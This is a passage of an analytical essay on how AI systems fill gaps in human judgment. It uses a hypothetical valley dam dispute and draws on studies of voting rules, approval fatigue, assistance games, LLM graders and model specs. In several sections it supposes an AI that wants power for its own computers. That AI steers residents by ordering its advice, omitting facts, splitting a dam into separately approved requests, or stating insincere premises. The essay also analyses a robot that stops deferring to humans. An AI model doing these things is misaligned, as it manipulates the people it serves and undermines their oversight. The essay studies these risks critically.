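The groups could instead take turns striking out one of the three undominated plans until one is left. This takes two turns, so the group that comes last never gets a turn.

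| Who decides | Plan |
|---|---|
| Farmers or town alone | dam |
| Fishers alone | wetland |
| Majority of the groups | dam |
| Groups strike out plans in turn, fishers last | dam |
| Groups strike out plans in turn, fishers first or second | mixed scheme |

As with lotteries and the Borda count, the list of plans affects the result. If the list also includes the status quo, all three groups get a turn and the mixed scheme wins in every order. If it includes the costlier dam instead, the dam always wins, because the fishers can strike out only one of the two dams.

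Another approach is to let people veto the loss of something they have a special claim to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest such a veto for copyright holders, even when most users would enjoy a model that can copy the holders' stories. If the fishers could veto the loss of the fishery and the farmers could veto the flooding of their land, only the mixed scheme and the status quo would remain, and everyone prefers the mixed scheme. But the groups would first have to agree on who gets a veto over what.

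### More questions than people can answer

Even an accepted procedure fails if people have to use it too often. An AI that asked everyone in the valley 30 two-minute questions a day would take up an hour of each person's day. Asking a random panel instead would save most of that time, but a small panel can miss small groups. If fishers make up 4% of the residents, a random panel of 12 will include none of them about 61% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 100.

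People also stop reading the questions. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But in an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused the one request that contained a clearly dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have cared less than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that would not easily explain the decline.

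An approval given in this state is not a clear judgment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of preference. Over longer periods, supervisors can also lose the skills they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this loss to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. After ten years of approving an AI's flood plans, a valley authority might no longer have anyone able to evaluate them.

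One remedy is to ask fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people do engage with some questions, although plans may simply contain more to object to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes similar measures, including reviewing plans before the AI acts, flagging irreversible actions and letting people redirect the AI during a task.

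People can also delegate within limits. The valley authority might let an AI adjust the reservoir within a set range of water levels but require a vote before anything that could permanently harm the fishery. Claude Code's automatic mode similarly allows actions that seem safe, blocks risky ones, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. This is good evidence for delegating the detection of dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid, but it does not show that an automatic check could choose between a dam and a wetland.

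Rules that people set in advance also have gaps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that a permission may not fit a later context. In a drought, for example, the farmers and the fish might both need the last of the water, and a rule for normal levels would not settle who gets it.

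### Acting while people decide

Sometimes there is no time for a vote. If the old flood bank is about to collapse, the AI could prop it up for a year while the groups discuss what to do. They all prefer the valley as it is to the valley after a collapse, so a clear judgment supports the repair if it is cheap and harmless, even though there is no clear judgment about what should follow. Temporary measures like this can keep options open without requiring the AI to choose among the plans.

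Acting quickly can also be a way to avoid a decision. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that obtains permits for a powerful company's infrastructure project, which displaces many people before they can respond through democratic means. Requiring irreversible steps to wait for the slowest group would prevent this, but it would also give people a reason to delay. Fishers who expected to lose a vote on the dam would score 4 while discussion continued and 1 once it was built.

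A deadline would limit such delays, but it needs a default in case the groups still disagree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the terms of an initial contract shape any later renegotiation, and the default shapes the groups' negotiation in the same way. If the default is the status quo, the groups can agree only on the mixed scheme. If the default is the dam, the farmers and the town have no reason to accept anything else.

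### Who writes the question

People can make the final decision and still have little control. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to put one's choice into effect, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. If residents depend on an AI for everything they know about the plans, they may have formal authority while the AI has most of the real authority.

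The AI that wants electricity for its own computers could influence people's choice without lying. It could describe the dam first and recommend it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. The AI could also leave out inconvenient facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an AI that expects people to revise its goals may withhold information to preserve its current ones.

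*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that an action may not itself contain the information people need to judge it. For example, an AI could ask separately to widen a road, open a quarry and divert a stream. Residents might approve each request without realising that the three projects were the first stages of a dam.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to ask might help reveal its aims, because an AI whose goals differ more from ours has more to lose from human correction. But they recognise that counting its questions would not work, because the AI could ask often about the colour of the dam and never about where the power lines will go.

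Some simple safeguards would make steering harder. The groups could write their own descriptions of the plans, and residents could record a first opinion before seeing the AI's advice. But the groups might still need the AI to explain the engineering.

### Disagreement about the procedure

People can also disagree about who should decide and how, which is the most serious difficulty. In the valley, a majority vote gives the farmers 10, the fishers 1 and the town 9. Taking turns to strike out plans, with the fishers going first, gives the three groups 5, 5 and 6 respectively. The farmers and the town will therefore prefer the vote and the fishers will prefer taking turns, so the groups disagree about the procedure as they did about the plans. A majority vote on the procedure would choose majority voting, but the fishers would have no more reason to accept that result than to accept the dam.

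The same regress appears elsewhere. Coyne recommends separate training processes for different values and acknowledges that someone must then decide how to resolve conflicts between them. That decision could itself rest on extension, evidence or authority. Kolt and colleagues note that an AI could follow the law where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer is based or where the people it affects live, and ask who has the authority to choose. Public consultation does not necessarily help. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), participants in one exercise to write principles for an AI proposed both accepting people of all races and religions and avoiding training on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Models also differed in how they interpreted vague principles.

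One reply is that people can agree on a procedure without agreeing on an outcome, especially if they will use it many times. Suppose the groups expect to make three decisions. Each time, the majority's plan would give two groups 9 points and the third group 1, while a compromise would give every group 5. If each group loses one vote, each gets 19 points in total from majority voting, compared with 15 from the compromises, so all three could accept majority voting. But if the fishers lose every vote, they get only 3 points and don't have that reason to accept it. Coyne similarly notes that majority rule has a stronger claim on the losers when they can expect to win on other issues.

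The regress can also stop without a final justification. People use courts and elected councils that they never chose from a neutral starting point, and many obey decisions they dislike because they accept the body that made them. If the valley has such a council, the AI can take the choice there without first proving that councils are the best way to decide. No council has comparable authority over humanity as a whole, so an AI whose choices affect everyone may have no body to consult whose decision people would generally accept.

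## Whether an AI can tell why a judgment is missing

Each of the main answers to the incompleteness objection suits a different kind of gap in human judgment. Prediction works best when people lack a fact, and aggregation or a shared procedure works best when they disagree. A vote, for example, can settle what people will do when they want different things, but it cannot show whether fish will return to a wetland. Picking, or leaving a person to commit, suits options that she cannot compare even when she knows the facts. An AI could use the right answer for each gap, but only if it can tell why the judgment is missing.

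It is difficult for an AI to tell why a judgment is missing because different causes can produce the same behaviour. The farmer who wants both irrigation water and a river where her children can swim may hesitate between the dam and the mixed scheme because she doesn't know how much water her fields will need, because she thinks the plans are equally good, or because she can't weigh water against swimming. If the AI makes her choose, she will name a plan in all three cases.

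### What forced choices hide

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon show how forced choices can lead an AI to stop consulting people. They use a version of the assistance game in which a human tells a robot which options she prefers, and the robot estimates her utility function from her answers. It can then carry out a new plan, keep the status quo or defer to her. If it defers, she either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

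Suppose the status quo is worth 0 to her, and the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If she always recognises a good plan, deferring is worth 5, because she will stop the plan when it is bad. But if the robot expects her to choose wrongly 40% of the time, deferring is worth only

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times (-6) = 1.8,$$

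so the robot does better to act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is always optimal if the human makes no errors and the robot is uncertain about her utility, and never optimal if she makes errors and the robot is certain. In 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone answers each, a robot that kept only a single best estimate never deferred.

They then consider a human who makes no errors but has two utility functions, one for each thing she cares about. When she must choose between options that she cannot compare, she adds the two functions together, using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. For the farmer, the dam provides all the water and no swimming, while the mixed scheme provides half the water and 80% of the swimming. If $w$ is the weight on water, she chooses the dam when

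$$w > 0.5w + 0.8(1-w), \quad \text{or} \quad w > 0.615.$$

If her weight averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, she will choose the dam about 38% of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat these reversals as errors. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to her.

She would never reverse a choice in which one option gave her more of both things. This pattern could reveal the cause, but a robot that treats all reversals as the same random noise will miss it.

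### Letting people answer that they cannot compare

If the farmer can say that she cannot compare two plans, the robot can learn a separate utility function for each of her concerns. In a demonstration by Benavoli and colleagues, a learning method recovered two hidden utility functions, apart from their scales, from 100 choices among 60 options. The researchers had specified in advance that there were two.

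With this answer available, no action is better than deferring to a human who makes no errors. Other actions may still be incomparable with deferring, though, and the robot in the model then does nothing. If the human makes errors and the robot is certain, some other action is still always better than deferring. An AI therefore needs to doubt its own estimates as well as accept the new answer.

An AI also cannot tell from her answer why she gave it. Someone with a single utility function who cannot notice small differences might give the same answer as someone with two conflicting functions, although the first person faces only a near-tie.

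In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tested how people use such an answer. They asked 639 online participants to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. In one part of the experiment, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same or say they did not know. In the other, they had to choose. Overall, 39% said "don't know" at least once, but only for about 3% of comparisons. Forced choices violated transitivity 4% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the strict preferences people stated when they had all four answers.

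Participants were good at recognising ties. When shown two identical gambles, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said "don't know". But when the researchers hid one payoff in each of two gambles, 36% said "don't know". Participants therefore gave the same answer for missing facts as for unsettled tastes. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes another way to look for ties, an experiment in which people may choose every item on a menu. Someone who is indifferent between the items loses nothing by choosing them all.

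People may also decline to choose for moral reasons. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group had to choose, while the other could also answer "flip a coin". The more popular patients received 83% of the votes in the first group. In the second, they received 89% if coin flips are ignored and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, so neither way of counting reproduced the forced choices. In a larger study, the researchers modelled several causes of indecision, such as two options being too similar or both being attractive, and no single model was the best fit for most participants.

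### Choices that an optimiser cannot recognise as hard

Wang (2026) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents cannot identify incomparable options, because they are designed to optimise. An agent with several objectives can add them up using fixed weights, but every pair of options then comes out either ranked or tied. It can instead list the undominated options, but that list mixes hard choices with easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it, since each does better than the other on some objective.

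The list also does not distinguish gaps from ties. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or may be unable to compare them. In either case, neither bundle dominates the other. Equal probabilities don't distinguish gaps from ties either, because an AI could assign them to two options when there is a tie, a gap or a missing fact.

Wang describes three resulting problems. The blockage problem is that designers cannot give such an agent values that have no exact exchange rate, even if every expert agrees on the range of acceptable weights. The untrustworthiness problem is that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. Wang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. We would find the student suspect if he chose easily. The unreliability problem is that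 a choice in the training data does not by itself show why the person made it. A traveller who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while deliberating.

The unreliability problem has the most support, because the forced-choice experiments show how much a recorded choice can leave out. Distrust is less certain to follow, since Wang acknowledges that people have long accepted ordinary software for which no choice is hard.

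Wang doubts several remedies. Handing every hard choice to a human would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car. Adding "incommensurable" as a survey answer would require people to distinguish it from indifference and uncertainty. Wang thinks this takes expertise, and a panel of experts would not represent the public. Nielsen and Rigotti's results support part of this worry, since untrained participants recognised ties but used the same answer for incommensurability and uncertainty. Language models might learn to predict which choices people find hard, but Wang considers this impractical because the data are scarce. Reliable predictions would be enough to sort missing judgments by cause, even if the model did not find the choices hard itself.

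Wang suggests, but has not tested, giving an AI several reward models with slightly different weights. If every model scores one option higher, the AI prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the AI is indifferent, and if the models' rankings differ, it treats the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option would not necessarily make the rankings agree, so the method could detect gaps that remain after such improvements.

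The AI's diagnosis would depend on which weights the designer included. In the valley, models that weighted the groups fairly equally would all choose the dam, but adding one that tripled the fishers' scores would make the choice hard. Wang intends the models to represent different acceptable weights, not uncertainty about which weights are correct. But the same set of models could represent either, so before the AI started, the designer would have to decide why a judgment was missing.

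An AI that correctly identifies why a judgment is missing still faces what Wang calls the resolution problem. A person can resolve a hard choice by reconsidering her priorities until she has a preference. An AI would have to change its own objectives in a similar way, which could lead it away from human goals. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build such an AI, since an AI could instead pick arbitrarily or ask a person.

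### Observations that could separate the causes

Some causes should leave different traces if the AI can question people more than once:

| Cause of the gap | After relevant information | After a small improvement | When asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | answers often settle | hesitation may remain | answers may vary |
| Tie | no change | the improved option wins | answers may vary |
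| Options that a person cannot compare | hesitation remains | hesitation often remains | answers may vary |
| Disagreement between people | each side keeps its view | each side usually keeps its view | each person's answer is stable |

Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether missing information explained missing judgments by giving about 300 new participants the exact probability of each payoff. Even so, 37% said "don't know" at least once, almost the same share as before. The researchers conclude that unsettled attitudes to risk were the main cause, and that more information would not help such people. This may not hold for other tasks. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half of the participants behaved consistently with a model in which people have incomplete preferences because they consider several possible probabilities.

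If information settles a person's choice, the judgment was probably missing because they lacked a fact. But if they still hesitate, the AI may have given them the wrong fact. The farmer might learn how much water her fields need and still hesitate because nobody has told her whether the river will be safe for children.

The small-improvement test can also mislead. McElfresh and colleagues presented people with two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but when people could flip a coin, most did. Two identical patients would presumably have been tied, and one fewer drink did not break the tie, so the test would wrongly class the patients as incomparable. Participants may have thought that one drink should not decide who gets a kidney. A larger difference might have changed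 their minds, but a large enough improvement can also settle a choice between options that really are hard to compare.

Repeating a question is better at separating disagreement between people from individual indecision. In the second study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 82 participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the most divided case, 53% of responses favoured one patient and 47% the other, yet participants gave their own more common answer 86% of the time on average, compared with at least 99% for the uncontroversial pairs. Someone who tossed a coin on each of 20 occasions would average only about 59%. Most of the split therefore came from people who held fairly steady but opposite views.

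A single round of answers could not have shown this, because 100 people answering at random can split as evenly as two groups of 50 with firm, opposing views. But repeating the question does not show why an individual wavers. Boerstler and colleagues found more reversals when participants considered a case difficult, which could reflect a near-tie, a missing fact or options that cannot be compared. People may also be unaware that they lack a judgment. When Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had to choose, they reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated elsewhere in the experiment. These reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people often said "don't know".

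Asking again can also change the answer. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports some evidence that people who had to choose learned their preferences during the experiment without new information. An AI that kept questioning the farmer might therefore create the stable preference it was trying to detect.

The AI can also compare answers within and between groups. If the farmers consistently favour the dam and the fishers consistently favour the wetland, their disagreement probably doesn't come from carelessness. It could still come from a factual mistake, as when the two groups held opposite beliefs about the sluice gate. To find out, the AI would need to give both groups the relevant evidence and see whether they still disagreed.

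### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Mistaking ignorance for incomparability can be expensive. In the earlier example, the fishers score the wetland at 9 with fish and 3 without, and the mixed scheme at 5. If the fish have an 80% chance of returning and a survey can establish the answer first, the fishers can expect

$$0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 5 = 8.2.$$

If the AI decides that the fishers cannot compare the plans and tosses a fair coin, they can expect only 6.4. The opposite mistake, surveying the river when the fishers already know the facts, wastes the cost of the survey but leaves both plans available. This second mistake is more serious when delay is dangerous, such as when the flood bank is about to collapse.

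That second mistake can do more harm if the AI acts on its predictions. If it assumes that the farmer has a hidden preference between the dam and the mixed scheme, it may act on its estimate of that preference and deprive her of the chance to commit to one herself.

Treating disagreement as error is the worse mistake for minorities. If fishers make up 4% of the valley's residents and all oppose the dam, an AI could mistake their firm opposition for a 4% error rate and ignore it. If the AI instead treats errors as disagreement, a few careless answers could block a judgment that everyone shares. Asking the dissenters again would help prevent both mistakes, and it would take little effort when there are few of them.

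An AI that diagnoses why a judgment is missing could also use the diagnosis to pursue its own aims. The AI that wants electricity for its computers could dismiss the fishers' objection as ignorance, or declare the plans incomparable and then pick the dam. People could check its diagnosis if they had the repeated answers and the information that each group received, and if someone other than the AI had chosen the questions.

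## How gaps are filled in today's AI systems

An AI can correctly identify why a judgment is missing and still fill the gap without telling anyone. Existing language models give some idea of how often this happens, because they regularly advise people and grade answers in cases that no clear human judgment settles.

### Silent and explicit completion

Developers often have one language model grade the answers of another. The grader picks the better answer using a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy and brevity. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies what graders do when the criteria conflict and the rubric has no rule for trading them off.

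In their example, someone asks how to get to a campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while answer B briefly recommends one. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria, and each answer passes the two that the other fails. If A's two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. The rubric allows either weighting, so it does not determine a winner.

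Let $x_k$ be the difference between the answers on criterion $k$, positive when it favours A, and let $W$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. A verdict has "specification support" if every allowed weighting produces the same winner. For A, this means that

$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0.$$

In the campus example, the sum can range from −0.4 to 0.4, so neither answer has support. The test works like the unanimity ordering, with weightings in place of people.

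A grader that has to pick a winner when clear human judgments don't settle the choice can do so in two ways. In explicit completion, it states an extra premise, such as that all criteria count equally, which narrows the set of allowed weightings. In silent completion, it names a winner without stating one. "Silent" describes only the verdict, not the grader's reasoning or intent. Both methods can produce the same winner, and people may agree with it, but only explicit completion gives them a premise to challenge.

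Under a strict unanimity rule, the Pareto criterion applied to a rubric, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In a conflict, each answer is better on something, so neither can win and the grader must defer, however lopsided the conflict is. A correct, complete and well-formatted answer that runs one word over the limit would not beat a short, wrong answer. If the criteria can have any positive weights, some weighting makes brevity decisive.

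### What graders do when criteria conflict

To test graders, Pan and colleagues generated 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger. They used five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. One answer was clearly better in 2,566 pairs, the answers were equal in 289, and the criteria conflicted in 1,345, or 32%. The researchers constructed the pairs, so this percentage does not show how common conflicts are in ordinary use.

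In the main test, six models with downloadable weights received the exact result for each criterion, so they did not have to judge the answers themselves. Their instructions were to label every conflict "underdetermined" and not to invent weights for the criteria or count which answer won on more of them. All six handled every clear win and every equality correctly, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts, depending on the model.

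Pan and colleagues then swapped the positions of the answers. Across the six models, a model picked the same answer in both positions in 577 cases, and every time it was the answer that won on more criteria, as the forbidden majority rule would require. Many other picks depended on position. GLM-4-9B, the model that picked a winner most often, chose the same position both times in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. In those cases the gap was filled by the order of the answers, which is hard to describe as anyone's values.

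These models answered without reasoning first. With reasoning turned on, three models picked a winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts. This nearly fixed the problem, but it depended on an explicit instruction to defer.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which also reasons, judged the text of the answers. With the explicit rule to leave the gap open, it never picked a winner in 400 judgments of conflicts. When the rubric left the trade-off unspecified, it filled the gap by picking a winner in 176 (44%). In 119 of those, it stated no premise, though its own assessment of the criteria showed a conflict. The researchers changed the output format along with the instruction, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

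### Gaps that disappear before the verdict

Some gaps disappear from the training data. Drago and colleagues point out that when someone cannot choose between two options, a common workaround is to treat the hesitation as irrational and discard the comparison. A model trained on the remaining data will still score both options, and the scores won't show that anyone hesitated.

Drago and colleagues propose a model that keeps these hesitations. It predicts the answer "incomparable" more often when each option is much better on a different objective. If one option is 3 points better on speed and the other is 3 points better on safety, the model predicts "incomparable" 94% of the time with one reasonable choice of its constants. If the options are identical, the most likely answer is that they are equal. A standard reward model that simply added up the objectives would predict an even split in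 both cases. But the proposed model is harder to train. The researchers prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that behaves this way can have a convex loss, so training may not find the best solution.

A grader can also remove a gap by scoring the criteria differently from people. MultiPref is a dataset in which four people judge each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For 23 pairs, all four agreed on which answer was better on each criterion, and their scores showed a conflict. Pan and colleagues gave these pairs to four reasoning models with the strict rule. GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and a smaller model did so in 25 of 29. These choices followed the rule because the model's own scores showed no conflict, so an audit that checked only whether the model had applied the rule correctly would find nothing wrong.

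People can also agree on the criteria and still score the same answers differently. Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to human scores, without an AI grader. The verdict contradicted a person's overall preference 0.6% of the time when they used that person's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when they used the average scores of the other three people. Using a single other person's scores had about the same effect, so averaging did not cause the increase.

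### The cost of declaring a trade-off

Explicit completion settles more comparisons but makes more mistakes. HUMAINE is a dataset in which people compare language models on four criteria and also choose an overall winner. The criteria are task performance, communication, adaptability, and trust and safety. Pan and colleagues compared the strict rule with two declared trade-offs on 30,425 comparisons:

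| Rule | Comparisons settled | Verdicts that contradict the person's overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict unanimity of criteria | 78.0% | 0.87% |
| Each criterion weighs 20 to 40% | 80.5% | 0.97% |
| Each weighs at least 10%, with a maximum of 55% for safety and 40% for the others | 79.7% | 0.92% |

The strict rule left 22% of comparisons undecided, including those in which the answers were equal on every criterion. Limiting each criterion's weight to between 20 and 40% settled another 756 comparisons, because any three criteria together then outweigh the fourth. The overall error rate barely changed, but the newly settled comparisons had an error rate of 3.9%, more than four times that of the rest. That is still low, and the trade-off would probably be acceptable for choosing between chatbots.

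Raising the upper limit on safety's weight to 55% made the rule defer whenever safety alone opposed the other three criteria. Suppose the AI in the valley treats the three groups as criteria and counts only which of two plans each group prefers. If every group must have between 20 and 40% of the weight, any two groups outweigh the third, so the result matches majority rule and no gaps remain. If the fishers' upper limit rises to 55%, every comparison in which they oppose both other groups becomes a gap again, and only one of the eight original gaps, between the wetland and the status quo, stays filled. Whether the fishers can block the dam therefore depends on a limit that looks like a technical setting. Publishing the limit would let the fishers see this effect without making the limit fair.

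The designer could instead infer the limits from people's own choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people from MultiPref, using up to four earlier choices from each. For two people, no set of weights fitted their choices. For the others, the method settled 110 more comparisons. The person had an overall preference in 106 of these, and the method got 16 (15%) of them wrong. A few questions evidently don't predict well how someone will make a new trade-off. The method also assumes that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of another, so it can't represent a veto.

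### Conflicts that written rules do not settle

Companies' rules for their models are much longer than a grading rubric, but they also have gaps. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for these gaps systematically in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three AI models write requests that put the values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also generated versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 requests.

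Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary conversation.

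Models from different companies may disagree because their companies' rules differ, so their disagreement doesn't prove that any one company's rules have gaps. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined five OpenAI models that were all subject to the same rules, the Model Spec. Three AI judges assessed whether each answer complied. The judges faulted all five models on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the models strongly disagreed.

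Some of these failures came from conflicts within the rules. If a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, granting it could break a rule about safety, and refusing it could break the rule to assume good intentions. In other cases, the rules were too loose to separate better answers from worse ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, but the judges found that every answer complied with the rules.

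The judges agreed with one another only 68 to 77% of the time. One parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. The written rule about accuracy did not settle whether such an omission counts as inaccurate, and the judges reached different conclusions. OpenAI's o3 accepted an answer that provided this curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission itself inaccurate.

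The study probably overstates the gaps somewhat, because an AI judge can misread a clear rule and a badly trained model can break one. In the random sample, the judges passed all five models on 76% of requests, even though every request involved a conflict of values. But the standard for passing is low, as the self-defence case shows.

### Whether models have preferences of their own

A model that consistently fills similar gaps in the same direction acts as if it had preferences, whether or not anyone chose them. Zhang and colleagues found such patterns where the rules were ambiguous. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The patterns were less uniform for other values, including social equity and business effectiveness. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models mostly repeat the same advice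 on evenly split dilemmas, which also suggests stable leanings.

There are reasons to be cautious about calling these leanings values. Claude 4 Opus identified the values that each answer expressed, but it was also one of the twelve models under study. More importantly, a leaning may depend on how the options are presented. In Pan and colleagues' main test, GLM-4-9B picked a winner in 1,091 conflicts, but it picked the same answer after the positions changed in only 176 of them. Testing only one order would have recorded hundreds of preferences that did not exist. People's forced choices can mislead in the same way.

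Even a choice that stays the same after reordering can come from a shortcut, such as counting criteria. This hardly matters in everyday use, because a shortcut influences users just as a preference would, but it matters more when predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. A model with a preference for efficiency might still favour efficient options there, while one that counted criteria would choose whichever option the most criteria on the new list favoured.

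### What developers ask their models to do

AI companies know that their rules cannot cover everything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that models often face questions with no moral answer that everyone could accept, and that greater intelligence does not reveal which trade-off to make. OpenAI therefore combines a few hard rules with many defaults, which apply when nobody has stated a preference and which users and developers can override.

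A published default is a form of explicit completion. For instance, OpenAI's Model Spec settles a conflict between warmth and honesty in advance by asking the model to be polite without telling white lies. Elsewhere, the Spec lists considerations without ranking them. To control side effects, the model should favour reversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the task and avoid unwelcome surprises, while also finishing quickly. Without a ranking, these instructions leave the same kind of gap as the rubrics that Pan and colleagues studied.

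In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi points out that these values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle hard cases.

The revised Spec uses several of the answers to the incompleteness objection. One is a neutral default on contested political questions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that if a user who has called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, the model should present the arguments on both sides unless the user explicitly asks for a partisan view. The model then doesn't have to guess which bias the user would like. But people can disagree about what counts as neutral. Zhang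 and colleagues describe two answers to a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one stressing social equity and the other the market. Both seemed reasonable, but both broke the earlier Spec's rule about taking an objective point of view.

For personal choices, the model may fill some gaps if it does so openly. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), when it compares job offers, it can use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it.

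In other cases, the model should return the choice to the user. Clubic describes a user who tells the model to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled. The airline waives the fee only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family, so it should admit that it failed and ask whether the user wants to pay.

OpenAI also limits how far the model may act on predictions of what a user would eventually decide. The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. This limit rules out the strongest version of the view that an AI should act on the judgments people would reach, at least for choices that belong to one person.

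Asking the user does not always settle which of their judgments counts. Someone might tell the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later order a chocolate cake. OpenAI has filled this gap by giving priority to the latest instruction, so the model should check once and then obey if the user confirms. But when the user made the earlier rule, they might have wanted it to take priority over later requests. Thezvi would prefer to let people bind themselves more firmly.

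Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes OpenAI as moving closer to Anthropic, since both companies now set out the values behind their models' behaviour. Both can be right, because OpenAI could start from values and still turn them into rules.

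When no rule covers a case, an approach based on character leaves more to the model's judgment, while OpenAI more often tells its models to follow a default or ask a question. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgment in situations that instructions do not address. Judgment can adapt to unforeseen cases, but a default is easier for people to predict and challenge. A model that relies on judgment can reduce this disadvantage by stating the premise it used.

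Whichever approach a company takes, its staff decide how to fill many of the gaps. OpenAI says that dozens of employees have written parts of the Spec and that public feedback has led to many changes, but people inside the company approve the final text. In Coyne's terms, the public provides evidence but has no authority.

The models also do not always follow the text. In March 2026, OpenAI measured compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range for its later GPT-5 models. CNA reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the October version.

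### From chatbots to agents that act

Asking the user works well for a chatbot because most of its choices mainly affect that user, who can also ignore its advice. But an agent that controls the valley's reservoir might have a farmers' cooperative as its user, and the cooperative has no right to decide for the fishers whether to build the dam. A chain of command determines whose instructions the agent should follow, but not who is entitled to make the decision.

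The tests also gave the models two answers to compare, but a more powerful agent would often write its own list of options. If it left out the wetland, a record of its verdicts would show no silent completion.

An agent could also use explicit completion to conceal its motives. The AI that wants electricity for its own computers could announce that it was giving all three groups equal weight and adding up their scores, which selects the dam. People could challenge that premise, but it would not reveal why the AI had chosen it. Pan and colleagues designed their method to detect missing premises, not insincere ones.

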